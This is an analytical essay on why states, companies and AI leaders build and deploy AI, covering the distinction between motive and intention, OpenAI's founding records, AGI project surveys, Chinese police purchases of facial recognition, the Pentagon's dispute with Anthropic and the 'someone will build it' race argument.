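# Why actors build and deploy AI: motives beyond commercial competition, and how deliberate harm differs from accident

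## What counts as a motive, and who the actors are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems to do work that would otherwise require human thought, such as answering questions, writing software or picking a face out of a crowd. People build and use these systems for commercial gain, but also for security, political control, personal power, prestige, professional reward or a cause they believe in, and some want to do harm. Commercial competition, meaning rivalry for revenue, customers, investment or market share, is the usual explanation for why people build AI, and it explains a good deal. It does not obviously explain why an army pays for research that nobody will sell, or why a professor spends decades on a computer model of the mind.

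An actor's reasons for building or deploying AI matter when something goes wrong. Someone may have intended the harmful behaviour, it may have been accidental, or someone may have used a system for a task it was unfit for. A fine might deter a company from cutting corners, but would probably do much less to stop a person who wanted the damage. Outsiders have to infer these reasons because they can't observe them directly, and imprecise terms make their inferences less reliable.

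### Motive, incentive, intention and foreseen side effect

Suppose a laboratory has planned eight weeks of safety tests on a new chatbot. After three weeks, the chief executive stops the tests and releases the chatbot.

A motive is the reason an actor does something. An executive who releases a model may want profit, want to be first, or believe that a more reckless rival will otherwise set the pace. An incentive is a feature of the actor's situation that rewards or punishes a choice, whether or not the actor acts because of it. For example, investors may owe a laboratory another billion dollars if it releases a model by the end of the quarter. Anyone who reads the contract can see that incentive and could easily mistake it for the executive's motive, but the executive may have forgotten the clause or planned to release the model by then anyway.

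An intention is what the actor is trying to bring about, as an end or as a means. The executive intends to reach the public before a rival does, and to stop the tests as a means to that. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1963), called motive the wider notion because some motives concern the past. Her example is revenge, as when a man kills someone because the victim killed his brother. An executive who releases early because the rival hired away her best engineers has this kind of motive, even if she hopes for no further result.

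A foreseen side effect is a result the actor expects and accepts but is not trying to bring about. The executive expects some users to get dangerous answers that five more weeks of testing would have caught. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard illustration of two bomber pilots. The terror bomber aims to kill civilians in order to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber aims at a military target and knows that the same number of civilians will die. A rough test is to imagine that the civilians are away that day. The terror bomber's plan would fail, but the tactical bomber's would not. The executive is like the tactical bomber in this respect, and would be relieved if no user ever got a dangerous answer.

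The line is less clear than this suggests. She stopped looking for faults on purpose, and releasing a model with unknown faults is hardly a separate event from that. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have not settled it. The everyday word "intentionally" also covers more than "intended". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a worker is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He poisons the household intentionally, though he neither intended nor desired the harm. An executive who leaves her chatbot running after she learns that it is giving dangerous advice is in much the same position.

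The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. For example, someone might say that a bystander who diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower intended the death, but that a bystander who does it to save five people only foresaw it, although the workman dies the same way in both cases. A company's critics and admirers can therefore attribute different intentions to it for the same early release, which is a reason to distrust any tally of "intentional" AI harms that relies on press coverage.

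### The actors

A developer builds a system, a deployer puts it into service and a user gives it tasks. One actor can fill all three roles, as a police force does when it builds its own face-recognition software and runs searches on it.

States and their agencies fund AI, buy it and use it on other people. Companies build most of the large systems, and their founders often own shares in the company and have strong beliefs about what AI will do to the world. Researchers decide what to work on and whom to work for. Many deployers, such as hospitals and banks, had no part in building the systems they run. Criminals mostly use models that other people made.

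Saying that a company "wants" something is a sometimes misleading shorthand. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the best-documented case. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with about $38 million of its earliest money from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who later sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for betraying the charitable mission. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes several of Brockman's private notes from 2017, which the suit made public. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," Brockman wrote that September, and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Musk told Altman in 2023 that "the fate of civilization is at stake". The people involved in this small organisation wanted independence, wanted money and feared for humanity,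 perhaps with several of these motives in the same person, so there is no single answer to what OpenAI wanted in 2017.

Funders and the people they fund can also have different motives. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) covers projects trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Nine projects had military connections, mostly research grants, and eight of those gave advancing knowledge as a goal. The military funders presumably had their own reasons for supporting the work.

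### Would they do it without the revenue?

Asking whether an actor would make the same choice with no revenue or market share at stake separates commercial motives from the rest reasonably well. If the answer is yes, commercial competition is not needed to explain the choice. The answer is clearly yes for the founding of OpenAI, since its donors gave to a charity that could not pay them a share of any profit. For the early release, the question is whether the executive would let the tests run their eight weeks if the rival had left the market and the investors had waived their deadline. If she would, her motive for releasing early was commercial.

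One way to test whether a laboratory has a motive other than money is to ask whether it would make the same choice if its budget stayed the same but the choice had no effect on its income. Asking what it would do with no income at all would tell us little about its motives, because it couldn't pay for computers and would have to stop almost everything it does.

Even then, the question gives the wrong answer in some of the most important cases, because money buys power. A founder who wants to control a technology that may reshape the world needs billions of dollars to build it, and competes for market share to get them. Without the revenue, the founder would stop competing for customers, and so looks like an ordinary businessman. The question can identify an intermediate goal and miss the final one. Brockman's notes show the same difficulty. He worried about "our ability to choose" and "the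 economics" together, and the quoted lines don't show which he would have given up for the other.

Prestige causes the opposite problem because it attracts money. A laboratory may publish a striking result for the honour of it and then attract investors and recruits. Some projects seem to exploit this. Fitzgerald and her co-authors set aside 39 further projects that advertised work on AGI but showed little or no sign of doing any, and suggested that some might be using the term to draw attention. An actor can also have two motives, each strong enough alone. A yes then shows only that the commercial motive was unnecessary, and the actor may still have welcomed the money.

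### Evidence about motives

Anscombe thought that to find out someone's intentions, we should begin with what the person does. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, objected that we can learn about one thing through another without the first depending on the second. Physicists learn about electrons from blips on an instrument, for example, but electrons don't depend on the blips. The objection changes little for an outsider, who still has to look at what actors do, but only as evidence of what they intend.

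Stated goals are the easiest evidence of motive to collect, but also the easiest to fake. Speakers may tailor what they say to an audience, and they may be wrong about their own motives. OpenAI's tax filings show both the value and the limits of wording as evidence. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the versions. From 2016, OpenAI described its aim as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and spoke of safe AI. In the filings for 2022 and 2023, it said it wanted AI that "safely benefits humanity". The filing for 2024, which came out in November 2025, says only that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, without "safely" or the clause about financial return.

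The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, was the first to point out the change, and he takes it as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. OpenAI replied that the new wording serves the same goal. The company certainly had a financial incentive to restructure as a more conventional for-profit business, because the $6.6 billion that investors provided in late 2024 would otherwise turn into debt. A company would rewrite its mission at that point whether its priorities had shifted or its lawyers were bringing the text into line with a new legal form. The removal of the clause about financial return is therefore weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI cares about, though it is good evidence of the company's obligations to investors.

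People write more candidly in private documents because they expect fewer readers. But these documents usually reach the public through leaks and lawsuits, where someone has selected the damaging lines. Brockman wrote in a notebook that "it would be nice to be making the billions". After a meeting at which he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, he also wrote that if they converted it within three months "then it was a lie". These lines suggest both greed and a scruple, but either could be a passing thought that didn't drive anything he later did. Newsday (2026) reported Brockman's testimony that his stake is now worth nearly $30 billion, though he had invested no money of his own. That shows what he gained, but not why he acted. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but its verdict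 on a legal claim does little to establish the founders' motives.

Choices that cost money are harder to fake, but they may rule out one motive without showing which of the others is the real one. Musk claimed more than $130 billion and asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm instead of to him, which nearly rules out winning the money for himself as his motive. He could still have acted out of concern for the mission, anger, or business interest, since he controls xAI, a competing developer. Roytburg judged that Musk's main aim appeared to be to bring Altman down. OpenAI's lawyers said that shortly before the trial Musk had warned Brockman that Brockman and Altman would become "the most hated men in America", though the judge did not admit that message as evidence.

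A public sacrifice is also weaker evidence of motive when it brings a reward. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole model people as mixing altruism, greed and concern for reputation in different proportions. When a good deed carries a reward, onlookers can no longer tell whether the person was generous or just wanted the reward. The deed then earns less credit, so people may do fewer good deeds. Praise can be a reward too. If customers pay extra to use a laboratory known for caution, its decision to hold a model back for five more weeks of testing reveals less about its values than it would if caution only cost it money.

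Researchers get the best evidence of cause from natural experiments, in which an outside event changes an incentive for one group of actors but not for a similar group. Suppose a court struck down investors' deadlines at half of all laboratories. If those laboratories then tested for longer than the others, the deadlines had been hurrying releases. Such events are rare, and there are only a handful of large developers to compare. Natural experiments also measure the average response to an incentive, so they reveal little about one executive's reasons. OpenAI's restructuring is not a natural experiment, because the company negotiated the change itself.

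### What AGI projects said they wanted in 2017 and 2020

The researchers who made the most systematic attempt to record goals across the field knew they were relying on the weakest of these kinds of evidence. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, Seth Baum tried to find every active AGI project in the world and found 45. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020, this time also searching a database of companies and a code-hosting site, and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

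They worked only from published material. For goals, they counted explicit statements by a project or its members, giving most weight to its leaders, and ignored the context and anything a parent company had said. They sorted the statements into six categories, including "humanitarian" (benefit to humanity as a whole), "intellectualist" (knowledge or the achievement itself), "profit" (making money for the builders) and "transhumanist" (benefit to advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI). A project could have several goals. The table uses the 2020 rules throughout.

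| Stated goal | The 45 projects of the 2017 survey | The 70 projects active in 2017 that the wider search found | The 72 projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Transhumanist | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Benefit to ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Animal welfare | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unspecified | 10 | 17 | 18 |

On a like-for-like comparison of the two surveys, humanitarian projects rose from 33 to 38 in three years and intellectualist ones fell from 28 to 26. In the full counts, humanitarian projects appear to double and overtake intellectualist ones, mostly because the second survey's better search found many small companies that Baum had missed.

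Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only three projects under profit, although 45 of the 72 were in for-profit corporations. Of those 45, 26 stated humanitarian goals, while 12 of the 15 academic projects stated intellectualist ones. The coding rule accounts for part of the gap. Several companies talked openly of selling AGI as a product, but Fitzgerald and colleagues did not count them under profit because none had explicitly said that making money was the goal. They also allowed that a company might sell AGI as a means to something else, and three corporate projects rejected profit outright. Even so, they thought the true number of profit-seeking projects might well be higher, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the 2017 survey states more bluntly that many of the corporate projects "presumably seek profit". Another probable reason for the gap is that companies don't need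 to state a profit motive, while stating a humanitarian one helps them recruit.

So the survey is a fairly careful count of public statements. The same caution applies to goals that no project stated. No project listed military advantage or its builders' personal benefit as a goal, but it would be surprising if one had, whatever its members wanted. Fitzgerald and her co-authors found no public evidence of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but they did not consider secret programmes.

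The field they described has largely disappeared. In 2020, two of the four largest projects were academic efforts in Lausanne to simulate the brain, and the other two were DeepMind, which Google owns, and OpenAI. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, according to Bloomberg's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025), technology companies in the United States and China spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, chips and staff, and AGI went from a fringe idea to the declared aim of leading laboratories. Anthony Aguirre's list of companies that have explicitly said they intend to build AGI or something beyond it includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He also quotes DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis as saying that the right to pursue general AI was part of the agreement when Google bought the company, so a founder's ambition became part of the terms of a commercial sale.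 OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit with Musk as its main funder, was valued at $852 billion by the time of the trial, with the original foundation holding 26% and Microsoft 27%. The stated goals still mostly concern humanity, but far more money now depends on them. American lawmakers have also begun to discuss AGI as a matter of national security, a motive that none of the 72 projects had put in writing.

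## States: security, military use and control of the population

Governments cite security as a reason for wanting AI far more readily than the AGI projects did. But "security" can cover at least three motives: to avoid falling behind a rival, to gain a military advantage, or to control the government's own population. A government may also enjoy the prestige of leading. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what the government would do if its rival stopped building AI and could prove it.

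### What each motive leads a state to do

A government that only wants to avoid falling behind a rival would be content to stop if the rival stopped too. Until then, it funds research and data centres and tries to slow the rival down. The United States, for example, began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, at some cost to its own chipmakers. Such a government will also resist any rule that binds its own developers but not the rival's.

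If a rival stopped developing AI, a government that wants a military advantage would see an opportunity. Such a government buys drones, targeting software and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one. It is also likely to exclude suppliers who want a say in how it uses their products.

The difference matters for arms control. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to build autonomous weapons. If each most wants neither to have them, and would build them only for fear of being the one without, inspections could reassure both enough that neither builds. If each most wants to be the only one with them, building is the better choice whatever the other does, and inspections won't help much unless someone can punish cheating. In both cases, officials can truthfully say they are building the weapons because the rival might.

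A government that wants AI to control its own population would still want it if rival countries stopped developing AI. Such a government buys cameras and facial recognition for its police, and it forbids or supervises whatever helps people to organise. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes one example. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required major platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization", and to update the registration when they change the algorithm. China also has rules on what chatbots may say.

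Different people can use the same system for different purposes. During the covid pandemic, China's Health Code gave each person a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they were free to travel. In 2022, when customers of troubled rural banks in Henan province wanted to travel to a protest, local officials reportedly turned their codes red, apparently to stop the protest. The system's designers may have cared only about the disease, but the officials needed no new technology to use it for this other purpose.

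### Unrest and facial recognition in China

Police can use the same camera to catch thieves and to identify protesters, so a purchase alone is weak evidence of their motive. Beraja, Kao and colleagues partly got around this problem in *AI-tocracy* (2023) by looking at when Chinese police made their purchases.

The researchers measured unrest using 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that extracts events from news reports. To identify purchases, they searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those awarded to any of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a company agreed to supply a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province with a system covering at least 30 million people. The researchers measured innovation by counting the software that the companies had registered with the industry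 ministry, as Chinese law requires.

They first compared each prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) with itself over time, allowing for nationwide changes from quarter to quarter. Police and other public security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events), purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations (roughly 0.7 of a contract). Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies were probably reacting to it.

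This correlation could still mislead, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as a source of unrest unrelated to police budgets. They combined 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China on the same day. An algorithm then selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Purchases also rose after unrest predicted in this way, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

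The direction of that effect is more trustworthy than its size. The algorithm splits the data at random, and across 100 different splits the median estimate was 0.24, close to the simple comparison. Weather alone was a weak predictor of unrest, so the method depends on days when people were already protesting elsewhere. A bad storm might also lead a local government to spend money for other reasons, although the result held when the researchers allowed for local income and government revenue.

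The agencies don't seem to have bought the AI to impress their superiors. After unrest, they also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. They measured how strongly local unrest responded to weather that usually encourages it, because unrest was one of the reasons for buying the technology and a simple comparison of places with more and less of it would have been misleading. In prefectures with one standard deviation more police AI, the response was about a quarter weaker. A one-standard-deviation rise in AI and cameras together cut it by at least half. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that richer or better-run places were driving the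 result.

The evidence that AI deters protest is weaker than the evidence about purchases. Nobody controlled the weather, but the police chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought more may also have done other things to deter protest. The researchers checked for police hiring and officials' hopes of promotion, but could not check for other factors, such as the use of informants. In two of the four versions of the main estimate, the effect of AI was significant only at the 10% level. Beraja told MIT News, in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that the finding "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest", which is about as strong a claim as the data allow.

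Beraja and colleagues also examined the companies that won politically motivated contracts, which they defined as those signed by a public security agency in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and about five of them were for commercial customers. Companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, but from a very low base, since only 1% of those that won these contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021.

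The researchers inferred the political motive from the contract's timing and buyer, and they acknowledge that they did not observe it. They also apply the label "politically motivated" rather loosely. Prefectures averaged 2.4 events a quarter, but a few had far more, so the median was probably very low and one or two events may have been enough for a contract to qualify. Contracts that public security agencies signed after quieter quarters also led companies to write more commercial software, by a similar or slightly smaller amount. The boost to innovation therefore seems to come mostly from selling to the police, who provide money and data, whatever their motive for buying.

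Beraja and colleagues claim that government spending on repression funds some of China's AI innovation, and that this innovation makes repression easier. They do not claim that the country's AI sector depends mainly on repression, or that AI is the main reason for its political stability.

### How much control the technology gives

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to trade and found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after domestic unrest. The same timing in other countries makes a political motive more plausible, although this finding comes from the same four economists.

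Most of the criticism concerns how well the technology works. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that it can't reliably predict who will cause trouble, because so few people do. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will probably catch all ten or miss one, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police set a higher threshold for raising an alarm, they will flag fewer innocent people but miss more of the threats. Better software reduces the errors, but the police still have to choose between more false alarms and more missed threats.

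Self-censorship makes political trouble even harder to predict. According to a review quoted in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Eddie Yang found that China's AI surveillance is poorly suited to predicting it without data from other sources, because people hide the opinions the government most wants to know about.

These arguments are compatible with *AI-tocracy*. Police can deter a protest by identifying people who attended the last one, without forecasting who will rebel. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising people already on file with the state. They also describe its limits in Iran, where street cameras did not keep millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The government survived by extreme violence, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

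*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points out that recorded dissent in China has continued to rise as surveillance has spread. That doesn't refute the finding that AI weakens unrest, since there might have been even more dissent without it. A government that overestimates a technology can still buy it to control its population. Carrozza and colleagues see the same motive well beyond dictatorships. Myanmar's military junta is interested in Chinese-style monitoring, but so are the governments of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia. Few of these governments could have built a surveillance state themselves, but they can now buy much of what they need ready-made.

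### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the United States, a dispute over a military contract has led two courts to examine the government's reasons. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

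Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, drawing on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. The company refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

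The Pentagon argued that a supplier with its own views about acceptable uses could interfere with military work. Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers. It fought in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

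The rulings concern different laws, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they attribute different motives to the same officials. Both could be right, since people can fear a supplier's interference and also want to punish its criticism. Separating these motives would require knowing whether the Pentagon would have done the same to a company that insisted on the same terms but kept quiet in public. There is no obvious example of such a company.

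Hegseth's January instruction is better evidence of a military motive than the designation is, because it covered AI contracts in general and he issued it before the dispute with Anthropic became public. But it doesn't show that the Pentagon was planning either of the uses Anthropic prohibited. A military might reject a supplier's veto on principle, or to keep its options open, especially for surveillance if the law allows more of it than Anthropic's terms did.

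Anthropic's refusal was costly, so it is some evidence of conviction. But the contract was small for a company that was seeking a $2 trillion valuation by September, and Anthropic may have expected the refusal to please customers and recruits. It probably lost more from the designation, which also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

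Five days after the appeals court's ruling, Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous and robotic warfare. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The Pentagon wants to launch it by October 2027 but needs Congress's approval. Hegseth promised "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months after the announcement, the project's leaders issued a memo setting near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

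The plan is stronger evidence of a military motive than a speech would be, because it commits staff and money. It may also create new motives. Hegseth says the command will have its own budget and authority to buy equipment. Once it exists, its officers' careers will depend on autonomous weapons, and they may defend the programme even if the foreign threat recedes.

Some of the people shaping the plans also have commercial interests. Alongside the command, Hegseth launched a 120-day study of future warfare under Elon Musk, the politician Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) summarises reporting by The Intercept, in which former defence officials warned that both initiatives were ripe for waste, fraud and abuse. Their warning explains why an outsider might suspect that someone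 proposed the command to enrich a contractor, though it doesn't show that anyone did.

### Is security a cover for industrial policy?

Critics of government talk about an AI race say that security is often a cover for industrial policy, meaning state support for favoured domestic industries. They can cite President Donald Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 as some evidence for this.

On September 13, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, Trump said that "negative forces" were raising dangers that wouldn't happen. He added that "whoever wins with AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Before a summit later that month with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he said of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). On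 September 29, he said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

By November, Trump sounded more open to rules. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). But later that month, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

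His view of the risks changed, but he kept returning to China, which suggests that rivalry matters to him, or at least that he expects it to persuade people. His position doesn't fit the modest aim of not falling behind, since he said in September that the United States was leading and that "I want to keep it that way", and he turned down joint rules that might have held both countries back. He also told CBS that China had no such restrictions, although China registers algorithms and reviews major changes to them. Those rules serve political control more than safety, but they still bind Chinese companies.

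Trump's reason for refusing to work with Xi was commercial, which supports the critics. One reply is that a state that expects to need AI in a war also needs companies that can build it. It will help those companies even if it doesn't care about their profits, much as a founder who wants power may need revenue to get it. We should therefore expect a state to support industry whether its motive is military or commercial, so we can't infer the motive from the support.

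The two motives are easier to tell apart when they call for different choices. The limits on chip sales took customers away from American companies. The Pentagon shut out one of the country's leading AI developers, although competitors may have gained the business. In China, police bought more facial recognition just after protests that the weather had helped to bring about, and a plan to subsidise AI companies would give them no obvious reason to buy it then. Industrial policy explains all three cases poorly. It better explains some of what politicians say about a race, because they give up little by making such statements, which please both companies and military planners.

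Governments can also use talk of rivalry as a cover for control at home. DataGovHub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China’s AI Strategy* argues that the United States is copying China's centralised approach to data in the name of AI leadership, and that this puts privacy and democratic accountability at risk. A central store of citizens' records would give the government more power over the population, whether or not it helped the country stay ahead of China.

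## Conviction and the pursuit of power among those who lead AI projects

The people who run AI companies also explain their haste by pointing to rivals, who are mostly one another. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, and Dario Amodei worked there before he left to co-found Anthropic. All three now lead competing companies. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) argues that each man sincerely believes the world will do best if his own company wins. Cowen draws on *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), a history of the industry by the journalist Kevin Roose, and sees its major theme as the three men's rivalry and how little they trust one another with very powerful AI.

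Cowen thinks money can't be the whole explanation, since all three are already rich. He accepts that they are selfish about power, meaning the ability to achieve their ends before anyone else does, but thinks they see little conflict between that and altruism. Roose is more worried and, according to Kirkus Reviews (2026), concludes that "we are running out of time" to align AI with human values.

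Cowen may well be right about how the three men feel. But he describes three motives as if they were one, and in some circumstances those motives would lead people to act differently.

### Conviction, distrust and power

Some leaders may believe that advanced AI would do the world so much good that somebody must build it. This belief alone gives them no reason to care who builds it. Leaders with no other motive would be glad to see a competent rival finish first, and might close their own company and send the staff to help.

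Leaders who distrust their rivals care who wins, but their distrust depends on facts about those rivals, so good evidence that a rival is careful and honest should weaken it. These leaders should also welcome an arrangement that prevents anyone from controlling the technology alone, even if it restricts them too.

Leaders who want power for themselves would not be satisfied by a trustworthy rival or by shared control. They would keep finding reasons to distrust the rival, and would accept limits on others' control more readily than on their own.

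People with any of these motives usually do the same things. They raise money, hire researchers, buy chips and try to release the best model first. Five days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Cowen wrote that the race to invest was intensifying and that spending on computing power is the real variable to watch. This is a good reason to doubt that the leaders want to stop even if their rivals don't. But it doesn't show which of the three motives they have, or rule out a commercial one, because even a leader who would happily slow down if everyone else did has a reason to keep buying chips until then.

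In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. This promise could distinguish leaders who wanted power from those who cared only about the good of the world, because only those who wanted power would find it painful to keep. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's values are good enough, so its leaders could avoid keeping the promise by finding fault with every rival.

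### "Someone will build it, so it should be us"

In a May 2015 email to Musk, seven months before they launched OpenAI, Altman gave a short version of the usual argument for joining the AI race. He wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *OpenAI email archives* (Habryka, 2024) collects this email with others that came out through Musk's later lawsuit. OpenAI has published some of the same correspondence, so there is little doubt that it is genuine.

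With its unstated assumptions filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone will build AI powerful enough to reshape the world, whether or not we try to.
2. How well that goes depends heavily on who builds it first.
3. We would build it more safely, or use it better, than whoever would otherwise be first.
4. We have a real chance of winning, and our joining the race won't add more danger than that chance removes.
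5. So we should try to build it first.

Critics reject the claim that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is inevitable. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of making this claim and of presenting themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from superintelligence. Their prediction is partly about their own behaviour, because they direct much of the world's spending on AI and help to make the prediction true by acting on it. The prediction is also vague about when someone will build superintelligence, which matters a great deal if ten more years would allow researchers to learn how to control it.

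A company asked to stop alone has a strong reply, which is that the others would carry on. But that is a poor reason to oppose a law or agreement that would bind all of them, and a leader who regretted the race would presumably want one.

Who builds superintelligence first matters most if the winner can control it and nobody else can catch up. If nobody knows how to control it, it could do as much damage in the hands of kind people as in those of cruel ones. And if several companies stay close together, being first may not give anyone a lasting advantage. Cowen hopes for this outcome, with Musk, Altman, Amodei, Meta and Google roughly tied.

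If Musk, Altman and Amodei each believe that "we" would build AI most safely, at least two of them are wrong. Each can also see two intelligent, well-informed people making this mistake, which should make him less confident that he isn't making it too. Cowen says that if we treat these executives as authorities, we should conclude that who gets the technology matters most of all. But they agree on that while disagreeing completely about who it should be, which we would also expect if each simply favoured himself. One of the three may be more careful than the others. We would have to judge that from his record, such as the safety tests he has paid for and the promises he has kept, because the strength of his conviction is almost no evidence of it.

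It is even harder to show that joining the race doesn't make it more dangerous. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI after disagreements, according to Booktopia's *The AGI Chronicles*. Musk also fell out with OpenAI and started xAI in 2023. Each time, people who distrusted the existing developers added another competitor. One commenter on Habryka's archive argues that OpenAI dramatically intensified the race, and that Google's laboratory DeepMind had no real competition before then.

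The founders could answer that a careful company at the front of the field can set standards, pay for safety research and persuade governments to listen. Some of that has probably happened. But nobody can observe what AI would look like today if Musk and Altman had stayed out, so claims about whether the benefit outweighed the extra competition are largely guesswork.

### The comparison with the atomic bomb

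People have previously built a technology they thought might destroy civilisation. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) went through Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to find out why.

Many of them made a version of Altman's argument. In 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned the British government that an atomic bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. But they wrote that Germany might be developing one, and that the most effective reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar weapon. A year later, their colleague James Chadwick concluded that a bomb was inevitable, because other countries would sooner or later have the same ideas. He began taking sleeping pills, and said in 1969 that he had taken them every night since. In 1943, he became head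 of the British mission to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

Tallarita also finds that states came to see nuclear weapons as a marker of national power, and that some people who understood the danger never quite believed in it. Frederick Soddy, a pioneer in the study of radioactivity, told an audience in 1904 that whoever controlled the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but he did not expect it to happen. Similarly, Tallarita says he has worried about superintelligence since 2015, but the worry has not meaningfully affected his life choices. This incomplete belief may help explain why concern about the danger so rarely outweighs people's motives for building AI.

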